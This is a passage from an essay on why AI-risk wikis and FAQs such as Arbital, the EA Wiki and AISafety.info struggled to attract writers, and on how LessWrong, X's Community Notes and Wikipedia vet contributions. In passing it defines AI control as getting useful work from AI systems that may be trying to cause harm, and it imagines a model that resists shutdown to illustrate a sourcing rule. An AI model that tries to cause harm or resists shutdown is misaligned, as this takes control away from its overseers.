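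Andreev's explanation therefore has the best support if it is limited to the claim that few people will spend ten hours on a page for a small site that offers them no money and little credit. It does not show that volunteers won't write reference pages at all, and several commenters cited Wikipedia as a counterexample to that broader claim.

Paying writers might have helped, but the team decided it would be too expensive at scale. They had expected to make a lot of money eventually, but Andreev admits there were too many steps between what they were building and any income.

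### Whether the format helped readers

The Bayes guide was Arbital's best chance to show that its format worked. Many people read and loved it, but Andreev couldn't tell whether they were responding to the format or to Yudkowsky's writing. In *Back to Basics* (2018), a blogger who came from Yudkowsky's older introduction praises the guide for adjusting to the reader's experience and explaining the same idea in several ways. One commenter on the postmortem had given up on understanding Bayes' rule, but then both they and their daughter learned it from the guide.

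These readers' comments suggest that the guide was good, but none of them compared it with the same text on ordinary pages. Someone less impressed guessed that Arbital's wiki features added at most about 30% to the value the writing would have had elsewhere.

The AI-safety pages also had admirers, including a commenter on the postmortem who rated them above Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* for giving people a concrete understanding of the subject. Another commenter had searched LessWrong for links to Arbital and found none outside LessWrong's own wiki, although a third had linked to at least one of the pages in a post. If even LessWrong's members rarely referred each other to these pages, the pages had not yet become standard answers.

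### The move to LessWrong

Andreev handed the software to MIRI, and the site stayed online, but nobody improved it much. In 2019, emmab published a copy of the pages in *Arbital Scrape V2* because the original was "unusably slow". Patrick Stevens, who had written a lot of the material, was grateful because he had asked for a copy about a year earlier and been told that it was too difficult. In the site's last years, nobody could register an account or log in.

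The LessWrong team worked with MIRI to import pages from Arbital in February 2025. The pages included about a quarter of a million words by Yudkowsky, mostly on alignment-related subjects.

The team rebuilt several features for use on any wiki page:

- lenses
- summaries that appear when a reader holds the cursor over a link, including several summaries for one page
- red links to pages that nobody has written
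- votable claims, which closely resembled an earlier prediction feature on LessWrong
- likes, which no longer affect the author's karma but help decide which pages appear first

LessWrong's 2025 import kept reading paths, requisites, page speeds and the stated relationships between pages only in a limited, read-only form. Visitors can still see the structure of the old guides, but nobody can make a path for a new subject. Paths had taken up much of the original team's time, and they are the main feature that LessWrong did not revive. The import largely matched what Andreev told LessWrong's developers in 2018, when they asked which features were worth copying. He said he most missed the hover summaries and the claims, and warned that computed paths would be hard to build.

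Lenses may be more valuable on LessWrong than they were on Arbital, because they address a problem every wiki has. If you rewrite a poor page on an ordinary wiki, whoever wrote the old version may be attached to it and argue for undoing your work. With lenses, you publish your own version beside the old one. Readers can like whichever version they prefer, and yours can become the main page if it wins enough support. Each version also keeps a single author's voice.

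Arbital's rules allowed lenses for different audiences but not for different opinions, whereas the LessWrong team describes its lenses as opinionated tabs. Two lenses on LessWrong could therefore contradict each other, and the likes would show only which one readers preferred. Lenses also don't help with small edits, which a moderator or the original author still has to accept or reject.

The method also needs many voters. A user's like counts as much as their strongest vote elsewhere on the site, and pages are ranked in the list of concepts by their best-liked lens, so a page with 30 points and a lens with 50 appears above a page with 40. Soon after the import, much of the score across the wiki came from two people who had gone through the pages and voted.

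There is little direct evidence of how much people have used the pages since. The announcement of the import was popular, with 288 points, but that could reflect relief that the writing was safe. *More about Arbital*, an overview that Andreev and Yudkowsky last updated in July 2016, has no comments, and its six lenses have 2 to 12 likes each. The page is about a defunct company, so this is weak evidence about interest in the alignment pages.

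After the import, at least one reader of an alignment page tried to dispute part of an argument about instrumental goals, but clicking the comment button hid the article and brought up an invitation to suggest changes to the page. A member of LessWrong's team agreed that the design probably needed to change.

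## Who writes, and why: volunteers, paid editors and credit

A lack of money and credit isn't enough to explain why so few people wrote for Arbital, since Wikipedia succeeded even though it doesn't pay its writers and most readers never learn who they are. But Wikipedia also had rivals, some with more money or more famous backers, that most people have forgotten.

### The encyclopedias that came before Wikipedia

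In *Almost Wikipedia* (2013), Benjamin Mako Hill studied Wikipedia and the seven English-language projects that tried to build a collaborative online encyclopedia before Wikipedia opened in January 2001. Hill recorded 11 interviews of half an hour to three hours, mainly with the projects' founders, and collected about 3,000 pages of archival text.

Nieman Lab's *The contribution conundrum* (2011), a report on a talk Hill gave while the research was under way, lists the seven. Interpedia ran from late 1993 to mid-1994 and the Distributed Encyclopedia from 1997 to 1998. Everything2 and h2g2, which began in 1998 and 1999, were still online at the time of the talk. The Info Network and Nupedia lasted from 2000 to 2003, and GNUpedia, founded in 2001, merged with Nupedia. Several built lasting communities of volunteers, but none came near Wikipedia's size.

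Hill gives three reasons why Wikipedia attracted so many more contributors. One is that everybody already knew what an encyclopedia looks like. The founders of the other projects often wanted to invent something new, and one told Hill that they had set out to discover what an online reference work would be. One of the longest disputes on Everything2 was over whether to keep a poem about a McDonald's dessert. Robert Fernandez, who was an editor there before joining Wikipedia, recalls that people could write almost anything on the site in any style, which was exciting but left newcomers unsure what to contribute.

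Another reason is that contributing to Wikipedia was easy. A reader who saw a typo could fix it at once, without an account, and never come back. Larry Sanger, who helped found both Nupedia and Wikipedia, writes in *The Early History of Nupedia and Wikipedia, Part II* that people had to learn Nupedia's whole system before they could do anything, while Wikipedia had "an almost flat learning curve".

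Hill's most surprising reason is that Wikipedia gave writers little ownership of their text. Everything2 put each contributor's name at the top of the article and awarded points and levels. Wikipedia records who made each edit, but only in a page history that few readers open. Hill argues that people are more willing to change a text that doesn't seem to belong to anyone. They may also feel less pressure to write something impressive, so they add a sentence or a paragraph at a time.

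In his 2011 talk, Hill gave another explanation that is not among the three in the 2013 paper. Wikipedia was the only one of the eight that didn't build its own software, so its founders could spend their time finding articles and people to write them. GNUpedia had several people working on its infrastructure and nobody responsible for articles. Another founder told Hill that "content was the community's job" but that there was no community.

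These explanations are plausible, but they rest on one success and seven projects that stayed small. Wikipedia differed from the others in several ways at once, so the comparison can't show how much each difference mattered. The founders were also explaining their own failures years later. In *Almost Wikipedia*, an announcement of the talk, Hill (2011) described the findings as propositions to test later on a larger dataset.

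### How the AI-risk references compare

Arbital did badly on every count. Andreev admits in *Arbital postmortem* that for a while the team had no good, short explanation of what Arbital was. The project was so broad that "Arbital will solve that too" became a running joke. Its pages were slow to write and often had owners, and the team built a lot of software before it had a community. For example, they couldn't test their question-and-answer system because hardly anyone was there to ask questions.

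The EA Wiki was much closer to Wikipedia. People already knew what a wiki was, and the software already existed as part of the EA Forum. Almost any member of the movement could contribute, and writers got so little personal credit that the forum's staff later considered showing people's wiki edits on their profiles. By Hill's criteria, the wiki should have done fairly well, but a few people still did almost all the writing.

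One problem was that forum users often didn't notice the wiki. A long-term user who read the 2021 evaluation said they had seen the tags above posts and occasionally added some, but had only just found the wiki section. They came to the forum to read a few posts or to publish one, and neither led them to the wiki. Another user had never clicked the link to it.

Longtermism (the view that the far future matters a great deal to what people should do now) is also harder to write about than a railway line. Someone who knows when a station opened can just add the date, but a fair summary of longtermism has to give the right weight to a dozen arguments, and a mistake in emphasis is hard to fix with a small edit. One forum user doubted that casual contributors could do this well, and pointed out that even on Wikipedia, one or two people often write most of a good article.

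The size of the audience matters too. Suppose one reader in a thousand is willing to write reference pages for free. A site with ten million readers will have ten thousand writers, and a site with five thousand readers will have five. If a clumsy editing screen puts off half of them, the large site still has plenty, but the small one is down to two or three. Hill's reasons help to explain why one general encyclopedia did better than seven others that could all recruit from the whole English-speaking internet, but they are less useful to a site whose subject interests a few thousand people.

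Some members of the movement therefore asked why they needed their own wiki. In an earlier forum discussion, one suggested copying facts from old posts into Wikipedia, which more people read and trust, and which had no page on longtermism at the time. Others replied that a general encyclopedia wasn't the place to list the year's effective altruism events in Europe, for instance, or to distil research spread across posts and chat groups.

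AISafety.info also uses a familiar format, the list of frequently asked questions. Readers can easily report a mistake in a comment, but the correction appears only after an editor accepts it, whereas on Wikipedia it would appear at once.

### Credit on the page and credit among contributors

Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, seems to be a counterexample to the idea that writers do better without ownership. Each answer carries its author's name, and users earn reputation from one another's votes.

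A mathematician was invited to write for Arbital but wrote very little. In a comment on *Arbital postmortem*, the mathematician called answering questions on Stack Exchange's mathematics site "too easy and addictive". Somebody asks a question, the mathematician answers it, and the asker soon votes for the answer or thanks them for a clear explanation. The question supplies the topic and shows where the asker is confused. Writing for Arbital seemed too much like writing for Wikipedia, which had never appealed to the mathematician, because the writer has to choose a subject and explain it to nobody in particular, and gets no credit for helping. Being asked to explain logarithms to Alice, then to Bob, then to Charlie would have felt quite different.

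A member of the EA Forum gave similar reasons for not editing one of the movement's earlier wikis. They didn't know who would read the page, or when, and they expected no comments and no one coming up to them at a conference to talk about it. They were slightly embarrassed to say this, and compared it to joining an exercise class, where you go because you want to be fit, but it helps on the day that other people would see you standing still.

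The same person had happily edited the Lithuanian Wikipedia, which hides its authors just as the English one does. They could look up how many people had read a page there. Contributors talked on discussion pages and in a Skype group, and gave each other small awards for their profiles. The front page featured an article of the week, and the best articles earned a special mark. The wiki was small, so the writer knew that the administrators would notice each new edit. A founder of the Czech Wikipedia has likewise credited that project's internal roles, feedback and status.

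Wikipedia does give credit, but mostly among contributors. Regular editors know who did the work, but a reader sees no name at the top of the page and feels free to correct it. A wiki needs both the lack of a byline, which Hill says makes strangers willing to change a sentence, and the recognition that the Lithuanian editor says made them come back.

Stack Exchange can put the author's name on an answer because the answer is a finished piece of work, usually written by one person for one asker, and doesn't need strangers to rewrite it. When users want a shared text, they can turn a post into a "community wiki". Anyone with enough reputation can then edit it, it no longer has a main author, and nobody earns reputation from it. The designers evidently saw that personal credit gets in the way of joint editing.

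When members of the EA Forum were considering a new wiki, they discussed research on why people contribute to Wikipedia. It found that people who kept contributing tended to enjoy the work and to think that the project needed them. Social motives mattered more to "meta-contributors", who help to run the project. One forum user worried that the people who start a wiki may be socially motivated, and may recruit others like themselves instead of people who enjoy writing entries.

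A new wiki can't easily copy Wikipedia's internal rewards, because an award from a fellow editor matters only if there are editors whose opinion you care about. The Lithuanian contributor doubted that an effective altruism wiki would ever be big enough for such rewards to work. If it were, they worried that the rewards might work too well and people would edit the wiki when they could be doing something more useful.

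The EA Wiki later let users vote on one another's edits. Its lead editor, Pablo Stafforini, expected this to increase participation and was somewhat surprised to see no sign that it had. This is only his impression, but it suggests that votes alone are a poor substitute for personal thanks.

### The EA Wiki's results in numbers

Stafforini knew the odds were poor. When he looked into other community wikis, he found that they appeared to fail mainly for lack of contributors. One earlier effective altruism wiki had closed after its data became corrupted and nobody had a proper backup, although it turned out that an outside archivist had saved a full copy before spam accounts took over the site. Another, on how to choose between causes, was almost empty.

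This time, the movement paid for an editor. Sempere counts two grants, of $17,000 and $34,200, totaling $51,200. A little over half of the second grant paid Stafforini's salary, and the rest paid for an assistant. Stafforini and Max Daniel commissioned Sempere's evaluation and read it before publication, so it isn't fully independent, but it is far more detailed than anything published about most similar projects.

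Stafforini had written 65,000 of the wiki's 115,000 words by September 2021, and another 32,000 came from an older site, EA Concepts. Volunteers wrote the remaining 18,000, which was 16% of the total, or 22% excluding the imported text.

The edits were even more concentrated. The table covers only forum users whom the organisers of an editing festival had named as participants, and each share is a percentage of all edits by the users in the table.

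| Contributor | Wiki edits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pablo Stafforini, paid | 2,142 | 67% |
| Michael Aird, the most active volunteer | 734 | 23% |
| Next most active volunteer | 49 | 2% |
| 33 others who made at least one edit | 250 | 8% |
| About 106 others | 0 | 0% |

The festival's organisers counted the paid assistant as one of the three people who made almost all the edits, but he isn't among the names shown. Paid staff therefore probably made more than 67% of the edits.

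Daniel had hoped that students and newcomers would find editing a satisfying way to contribute, but only six people in the table with less than 100 karma had edited the wiki, and they made 12 edits in total. Sempere also doubts that the movement would have lost much without the wiki, because newcomers can write comments or posts instead, with similar benefits.

The editing festival in spring 2021 was a direct attempt to recruit volunteers. The forum's staff asked people to edit wiki pages and to tag old posts so they would be added to those pages. They offered at least $5,000 in prizes, which winners could give to charity.

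Participants tagged every post with at least 25 karma and nearly all of those with 20 to 24. In the first week of May, they added about 100 tags a day, roughly three times as many as in the first week of April. One person who had written only one comment on the forum added more than 800 tags. Wiki pages had about 16,700 views between 1 April and 24 May, up from 4,400 between 1 January and 24 February. Some of the increase came from redirecting visitors from EA Concepts, but that site lost only about 4,000 views, so most of the increase was new traffic.

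Very few participants wrote anything, and tagging fell back to its old rate when the festival ended. Tagging a post takes a few seconds and can't go badly wrong, while writing an entry takes research and judgement. The festival therefore supports Hill's claim that people contribute more when it is easy, but the extra contributions were mostly tags. The organisers' list of thanks also includes several accounts with names like advertisements for escort services, so the number of participants is slightly overstated.

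It is harder to tell whether the pages were worth the money. Sempere puts the cost at 79 cents per word Stafforini published, or about 25 cents if his unpublished notes count. That is cheap for specialised writing. Each page view cost about 75 cents, compared with roughly 10 cents for a view of one of Rob Miles's videos about AI risk. The two kinds of view are not equivalent, but the difference in cost is large.

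The most discouraging finding is that readers spent roughly an hour on the wiki for every hour that one experienced editor put in, before counting the assistant's or the volunteers' time. This holds for any of the three estimates of reading time. Stafforini worked 20 to 35 hours a week, or 1,040 to 1,800 hours a year. A member of the forum's staff put total reading time at 1,800 hours for the year to October 2021. Sempere gives 1,016 hours, but the numbers behind that figure, 68,627 views of 77 seconds each, come to about 1,470 hours.

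This comparison is a little unfair to the wiki. One forum user said they might look at a wiki page for 20 seconds and then spend ten minutes on an article they found through it. Several readers said they valued the lists of posts more than the text above them. If so, much of the wiki's usefulness came from tagging, which volunteers were willing to do.

Stafforini had put breadth first, so most entries were very short. When he cut his hours while waiting for a new grant, traffic barely changed. Reference pages keep their readers with less upkeep than news or comment, at least where the facts don't change.

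Sempere reports that Stafforini's working week had shrunk from 35 hours to 20, possibly because of burnout, and that feeling unappreciated may have contributed. Unlike Arbital's writers, Stafforini was paid, but he seems to have lacked the kind of thanks that the mathematician got on Stack Exchange.

Sempere concluded that the wiki was probably worth funding for its future value, though its value so far didn't justify its cost. He thought Stafforini might find something more ambitious to do. Forecasters had given the wiki a 70% chance of surviving, and it has survived as part of the forum. However, its outdated page on AI Impacts suggests that nobody checks every entry. Forum staff once estimated that volunteers could keep it running on 15 to 20 hours a month, enough for a few dozen small edits and a couple of new articles. A critic who had worked on an employer's internal wiki thought the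 estimate was far too low.

At least one wiki of this kind has struggled less. A contributor to the EA Wiki objected that Daniel's list of disappointing projects left out the new LessWrong wiki, which seemed fairly active and fairly good. It too consists largely of tag pages inside a busy forum, so its writers don't have to attract readers from scratch.

### AISafety.info

Rob Miles already had a large YouTube audience when he founded his site, an advantage that Arbital and the EA Wiki lacked. The site's format also solves part of the mathematician's problem. Writers know what a page has to explain because it has a question at the top, though they still don't know who is asking.

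Volunteers for the project could comment on drafts, join Miles's chat server, or attend write-a-thons, short events where people wrote answers together. But most of the sustained work came from distillation fellowships, which paid people $2,500 a month to write and edit. The first two fellowships each lasted three months.

AISafety.info had 280 published answers when it soft-launched in October 2023, with hundreds more in draft. Its 2023 funding proposal, *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI*, describes a remote team of five to ten fellows. The project had received about $46,000 from one funder and $54,000 from another for fellowships, which comes to about $360 per published answer. The fellows' answers may have cost more or less than that, because volunteers wrote some of the 280, and the fellows also revised old answers and worked on the unpublished drafts.

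Volunteers wrote the software, which worked less well than paying for the text, at least at first. Visitors to the soft launch complained that opening one answer filled the page with others and that it was hard to get back to where they had been. The team had planned a redesign and was looking for a volunteer to lead it. It had applied for money to pay developers, without success.

The launch did attract useful criticism, including from people who knew little about AI. One reader who claimed no AI expertise offered to help with clarity and went through the opening paragraph for newcomers sentence by sentence. The paragraph described AI systems as increasingly capable, and the reader asked what they were capable of. Editors can easily miss a gap like that after months of working on the subject. The reader pointed it out in a few minutes and didn't have to write a replacement.

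About 15,000 people visited the site in the 30 days before the soft launch, with very little promotion. Steven Kaas, who led the fellows, warned that this number was weak evidence of longer-term traffic. The team planned to improve the site before announcing it in a video on Miles's channel.

The team later narrowed its aim. AISafety.info's *Community Feedback Request* introduces two new guides for busy people with no background in the subject. One is a single 16-minute article, and the other is a set of 14 articles that take three to five minutes each. The team hoped for between a few thousand and tens of thousands of views, most of them from a video that Miles was making. It asked for any feedback, even ten words. The single article has to work from beginning to end for one kind of reader, so it is closer to an essay than to a reference entry.

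The site also has a chatbot for questions that the written answers don't cover. According to AISafety.info's *How does the Stampy chatbot work?*, the chatbot searches a curated collection of writing on AI safety for relevant passages, and a language model summarises them with links to the sources. Writers therefore don't have to guess what people will ask.

*Stampy chatbot usage recordings*, a review of screen recordings from June to early August 2024, found that people didn't ask the chatbot very much. Much of the early activity came from developers testing the program. Many other visitors scrolled around and left. Some clicked on a suggested question and seemed to read the answer, but fewer went on to another question.

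A few visitors did have serious questions. A game programmer in Cape Town was thinking of switching to AI safety and wanted advice. Someone in São Paulo asked why a superintelligent AI wouldn't just change its own objective to an easier one. The reviewer found the chatbot's replies satisfactory. The mathematician enjoyed writing for known askers like these, but a program answered them, so no volunteer had the pleasure of helping. Another visitor typed "What is instrumental convergence?" and got a generated reply, although the site already had a human-written answer.

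AISafety.info was still publishing in 2026, but it has been short of money. Alignment Research Feed lists an article it published on 26 February about representation theorems, a topic in the mathematics of preferences. *Keep Stampy Alive*, an undated appeal from the AISafety.info team, said the project was "about to die" and had cut its spending from about $12,000 a month to $6,000. The team wanted $40,000 to continue for three or four months, finish a better chatbot and a video with Miles, and try translations and short videos. The page showed $395 in donations.

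### What the money bought

Both projects got a lot of text for their money. Stafforini wrote more than half of the EA Wiki on a modest salary, and AISafety.info used about $100,000 of fellowship funding to produce much of a working reference. Paid editors will also do dull jobs and take direction, which volunteers may not. Fernandez describes how Wikipedia's established editors have fought changes meant to help newcomers and ordinary readers. In 2014, administrators of the German Wikipedia tried to remove a new picture viewer, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, blocked them with a lock that even administrators couldn't override. The Foundation removed the lock a year later, but editors still bring it up.

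Neither project's payments produced a large group of people who would keep writing without pay. Paying an editor may even have discouraged volunteers, since people who contribute because they think a project needs them may see less reason to help one that already has an editor on a full-time grant. But this is unlikely to be the main explanation, because the movement's earlier wikis had no such editor and also ran out of contributors. Aird's 734 edits also show that a paid editor doesn't discourage everyone.

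Prizes had a similar limit. They increased tagging for a few weeks, but people returned to their old habits when the festival ended. A grant can last longer, but a project faces the same difficulty when the money runs out, as AISafety.info found.

Chris Watkins, who has run the sustainability wiki Appropedia, told a member of the EA Forum that a new wiki needs at least one technically skilled person who is committed to managing it, perhaps for pay, and about five others who can be counted on to write. He said it should also have enough likely users before it opens. The EA Wiki had Stafforini as manager, with his assistant and Aird as regular writers, so it was about three regular writers short of what Watkins advised.

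## How contributions are checked: votes, reviews and editorial rules

A small team of editors can check a few hundred answers on AISafety.info. But LessWrong's users wrote 4,826 posts in 2024 alone, so the site leaves most of the judging to readers' votes.

### Karma and agreement votes

A vote on a LessWrong post or comment changes its score and its author's karma. A higher score makes the post or comment more visible. One click gives a normal vote, and holding the button down gives a strong vote. How many points a vote is worth depends on the voter's own karma. jimrandomh, one of the site's developers, lists the values on a help page last edited in April 2024, and the table shows some of them.

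| Voter's karma | Normal vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

Suppose a newcomer writes a comment, which starts with one point because authors upvote their own comments by default. Three other newcomers upvote it, adding one point each, and a user with 1,200 karma upvotes it, adding two. Then a user with 12,000 karma strongly downvotes it, which subtracts nine. The comment ends at −3, although four readers upvoted it and one downvoted it.

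The EA Forum copied this system from LessWrong. Toby Tremlett, who works on the forum, defended it in *Poll*, a 2025 discussion of whether people with more karma should have more powerful votes. He thinks that people with high karma usually have good taste in forum posts, and that their extra voting power helps keep moderation sustainable. He agrees most of the time when voters push a post below zero. This is a moderator's impression, and people who share the regulars' taste will naturally approve of their decisions.

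A single score can't show whether readers thought a comment was badly argued or simply disagreed with it. LessWrong therefore added a separate agreement vote to comments. These votes affect neither the author's karma nor the comment's visibility, so a careful argument for an unpopular view might get +20 karma and −15 agreement. The EA Forum adopted the same feature about two months later.

Some users disliked the change. One saw +8 karma and −9 agreement on a comment and couldn't tell whether the same people had upvoted it and disagreed with it. Agreement votes are weighted too, so one experienced user could bring a comment's agreement score to −10 alone. A comment that makes four claims still gets only one agreement score. Another user feared that people would click "disagree" instead of writing a reply, and so would never have to work out what they disagreed with.

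Someone else offered to bet that the two scores would match in most cases. That may well be right, but the feature is useful mainly when the scores differ. One supporter described it as a faster, coarser version of Arbital's votable claims.

### Who can post on the Alignment Forum

The Alignment Forum also relies on members chosen by its administrators to check contributions. It shares software and a database with LessWrong, and everything on it also appears there. According to the forum's 2021 *Welcome & FAQ!*, between 50 and 100 members could post without review, and any member could promote someone else's LessWrong post or comment to the forum. The forum's karma is separate from LessWrong's.

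The administrators were likely to invite someone to become a member only if several existing members were excited about that person's work, so working on alignment professionally wasn't enough.

*The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership* is a complaint by a researcher who had applied to join three times. They had co-written a review of interpretability research that appeared on the forum, but couldn't answer comments on it there. They said it had been easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference than to get this post onto the forum. They could comment on LessWrong and hope that a member would promote the comment, but found this very passive.

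A member of the LessWrong team apologised and said the problem with replies was a bug. He explained that the team didn't answer applications, but kept them to inform its next round of invitations. Members act more like curators than authors, so the team invited only people it trusted to choose what others would read. Almost every researcher the team consulted when setting up the forum had said they wouldn't take part in an open one.

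The team had also rejected a submission queue, because authors would get no replies or votes while they waited. But by August 2021, non-members could submit posts, which went up on LessWrong, where anyone could discuss them during the review. Authors got a decision within three days, with at least a sentence of explanation if the post was rejected.

Curation fails if the curators lose interest. In *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum?*, someone about to take over the job admits that for a while nobody had been paying active attention to promoting posts or adding members. The new curator planned to ask whether they would reliably promote a person's comments, but found it hard to say what made a comment helpful.

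### Judging posts again a year later

A new post gets its votes before anyone knows whether its ideas will last. Each winter, LessWrong holds an Annual Review of the previous year's posts, which it describes as something like the site's own peer review. It has three stages:

1. In two weeks of preliminary voting, a post needs positive votes from at least two people.
2. In four weeks of discussion, it needs at least one written review.
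3. In two weeks of final voting, users choose the posts that proved most valuable.

*Are we full of bullshit?* (2025), which announced the latest Review, explains why the site needs one. Most arguments on LessWrong can't be tested the way mathematicians can check a proof or physicists can often repeat an experiment. Even when researchers can easily run an experiment on an AI model, it may be unclear how much the result reveals about the danger from future systems. The organisers want reviewers to report what a post did for them. "This post is great" is much less useful than "I sent this to seven people and it helped them understand X".

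Each voter has 500 points. A vote of strength 1 uses 1 point, strength 4 uses 10 and strength 9 uses 45, which fits the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 for strength *n*. A voter can cast 11 votes at strength 9 or 50 at strength 4. Each extra unit of strength uses more points than the last, which discourages people from giving every post they like the maximum. The software then multiplies each vote by the voter's strong-vote weight. A vote of strength 9 counts as 54 from someone with 1,000 karma and 90 from someone with 25,000.

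The figures below come from *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* and *Voting Results for the 2024 Review*.

| | Posts from 2023 | Posts from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Written | 6,264 | 4,826 |
| Nominated | 662 | 671 |
| Reviewed, with a positive vote total | 209 | 196 |
| Selected as the year's best | 50 | 50 |
| People who wrote reviews | 100 | 94 |

In the latest Review, 363 people voted, but only 135 cast six or more votes. About 86% of the posts from 2024 weren't nominated, so nobody looked at them again as part of the Review.

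That is a problem if the aim is to find mistakes. One critic pointed out that the Review looks for posts that held up, when a test of the site's judgement should look for popular posts that turned out to be wrong. They suggested an "anti-review" to pick the worst of these, though they expected it to be socially unpleasant. Someone replied that people can already compare the most upvoted posts with the Review's results. This would identify posts that might be wrong, but a post can also miss the final vote because nobody reviewed it, and you can't tell from a low rank what was wrong with a post.

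The rules also discourage some criticism. If a bad post has no reviews, the first person to review it critically makes it eligible for the final vote. One user proposed that critical reviews shouldn't count towards eligibility. Another pointed out that only very active users would have read enough posts to spend all 500 points, which gives them more influence even before karma is applied.

If a critical review of a winning post earns at least 10 karma, the site shows the review whenever it features the post. For example, a leading post in an earlier Review argued for AI control, which means getting useful work out of AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm. People who skim the list of winners see John Wentworth's objection beside the post.

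### Do insiders reward each other?

Forum users have argued for years that weighted votes encourage groupthink. In *Eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum*, an EA Forum user was alarmed to learn that insiders could have 16 times the voting power of outsiders. The actual gap on that forum was smaller. Another commenter noted that nobody there had reached 25,000 karma, which on LessWrong's scale limits a strong vote to nine points. Someone else defended the system as a walled garden with walls low enough to climb.

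A nine-point vote has a lot of influence on a comment that only five people vote on. *Revisiting the karma system* reports that its writer had published fewer than a dozen top-level posts on the EA Forum but had a strong vote that was worth five points and close to six. It also raises a concern about inflation. Users' votes gain weight as they earn karma, so a recent post can outscore an older one that readers liked just as much.

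Another objection is that karma measures how much time people have. One user thought it absurd that their vote counted about three and a half times as much as the vote of a successful academic who was too busy to post often. The user compared weighted karma to a long job interview, which also favours people whose time isn't worth much.

Critics also doubt that a high score means a post is important. A commenter on *What is the relationship between impact and EA Forum karma?* suspects that posts with hundreds of points tend to come from well-known people or to repeat a favourite idea. A commenter on *Forum karma overrates some posts* explains that karma reflects a post's appeal to the whole audience, so specialist posts score lower because fewer readers can follow them. For example, suppose 2,000 people see two posts, and one in ten of those who understand each post upvotes it. A post that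 everyone understands gets 200 votes, while one that only 100 people understand gets ten.

There is a little evidence on whether regular users have unusual taste. In the first Review, only users with at least 1,000 karma could vote. The next year, the organisers let others vote too, compared the results, and found no major differences in roughly the top 10 or top 50. This suggests the weighting doesn't change the winners much, at least when many people vote. But the other voters were also LessWrong users, so the comparison can't show what an outside expert would have chosen.

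It is harder to tell whether voters favor familiar authors. Joe Carlsmith took first place in the latest Review and had six of the top 50 posts. He is well known on the site, but he is also a careful writer, and either could explain the result. In a fair test, people would judge posts without seeing the authors' names, and ideally they wouldn't have read the posts before.

Reviewers who disagree with voters can still have some influence. The organisers thanked Zack Davis as the reviewer voters disagreed with most, and the post's author said that at least one of his reviews had influenced their vote, which few reviews did. Voters' lack of expertise may be a more serious weakness. One participant in an earlier Review said they often couldn't cast an informed vote on the AI posts because many were too technical.

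### Community Notes

In the Community Notes system on the social network X, volunteers write short corrections or explanations for other people's posts, and other volunteers rate these notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other agree that it is helpful.

Nobody has to state their politics. The software finds the usual sides from people's past ratings. It counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, then tries to predict each rating with this formula:

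*r*<sub>un</sub> = μ + *i*<sub>u</sub> + *i*<sub>n</sub> + *f*<sub>u</sub> × *f*<sub>n</sub>

- *r*<sub>un</sub> is the predicted rating that user *u* gives note *n*.
- μ is a baseline for all ratings.
- *i*<sub>u</sub> is how generous the user tends to be.
- *i*<sub>n</sub> is how helpful people find the note after the model allows for their viewpoints.
- *f*<sub>u</sub> is the user's position on the main line of disagreement.
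- *f*<sub>n</sub> is the note's position on that line.

If the user and the note are on the same side, the last term is positive and raises the predicted rating. High ratings from only one side are therefore explained by that term rather than by *i*<sub>n</sub>. In the basic version of the model, X shows a note once *i*<sub>n</sub> reaches about 0.40.

Imagine two notes, each with 50 ratings. The raters are at +1 or −1 on the line of disagreement, all are equally generous (so *i*<sub>u</sub> is 0), and μ is 0.2. For the first note, all 40 raters at +1 choose "helpful" and all 10 at −1 choose "not helpful". The formula fits this perfectly if *i*<sub>n</sub> is 0.3 and *f*<sub>n</sub> is 0.5, because 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0. For the second note, 70% of the raters on each side choose "helpful". Here *i*<sub>n</sub> is 0.5 and *f*<sub>n</sub> is 0. The first note has more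 support overall, 80% against 70%, but X would show only the second. (The real software also penalises large values, which this example ignores.)

The notes that pass are usually accurate, at least on subjects with good published evidence. Matthew Allen and colleagues (2024), in *Characteristics of X (Formerly Twitter) Community Notes Addressing COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation*, checked 205 notes and judged 97.5% of them entirely accurate.

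Delay is a bigger problem, because a note isn't shown until it has enough ratings from both sides. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Isaac Slaughter and colleagues (2025) found that after a note appeared, people reposted the post about 46% less than they otherwise would have. Over the post's whole life, the reduction was only about 12%, because most of the reposting had happened before the note appeared.

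The method also fails when one side refuses to accept a correct note, which would often happen in disputes about AI risk. Optimists and pessimists could agree that someone had misquoted a survey, but are much less likely to agree that a theoretical argument deserves more weight.

A LessWrong user once suggested a similar system for the forum. It would use agreement votes to group like-minded users, then give more weight to comments that were popular across groups. This is a good idea for finding arguments that opponents respect. But X has an enormous number of ratings, while only 363 people voted in LessWrong's latest Review, so stable groups could be hard to find on LessWrong.

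### Wikipedia's rules

Wikipedia's editors rarely settle what an article says by counting votes. Anyone can make an edit, and anyone else can change it, undo it or ask for a source. If people disagree, they argue on the article's discussion page and may invite other editors to comment. They are supposed to base their arguments on three rules:

- Verifiability means that readers must be able to check a statement against a reliable published source.
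- Neutral point of view means that an article must cover the significant published views fairly and give each one space in proportion to its support in reliable sources.
- No original research means that editors may not add their own findings or arguments. They also may not combine two sources to reach a conclusion that neither one states.

These rules suit arguments between strangers. If two editors disagree about the share of AI researchers who expect a catastrophe, they can look up the survey, check the number and name the survey in the text, without having to decide which of them understands AI better. If another survey gives a different number, the article can report both. The method fails when the reliable sources are wrong, because the article will repeat the mistake until someone publishes a correction.

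The same rules exclude new arguments, including good ones. An editor who noticed the gap in Bostrom's argument about instrumental convergence could not point it out in a Wikipedia article, but could report that Thorstad had done so in a paper. The editor also could not cite one source's figures on how often a model resists shutdown and another source's report that a power company uses the model, and then conclude that the electricity supply is at risk.

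Much of the AI-risk debate began in blog posts and forum comments, which Wikipedia's editors generally don't accept as reliable sources. They make an exception for recognised experts whose work on the subject has already appeared with independent publishers. These rules work well for ideas that have reached books and journals, but they keep people from first testing ideas on Wikipedia. A site like Arbital, which wanted to host new arguments, needed another way to judge them.

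### Why votes on wiki edits did little

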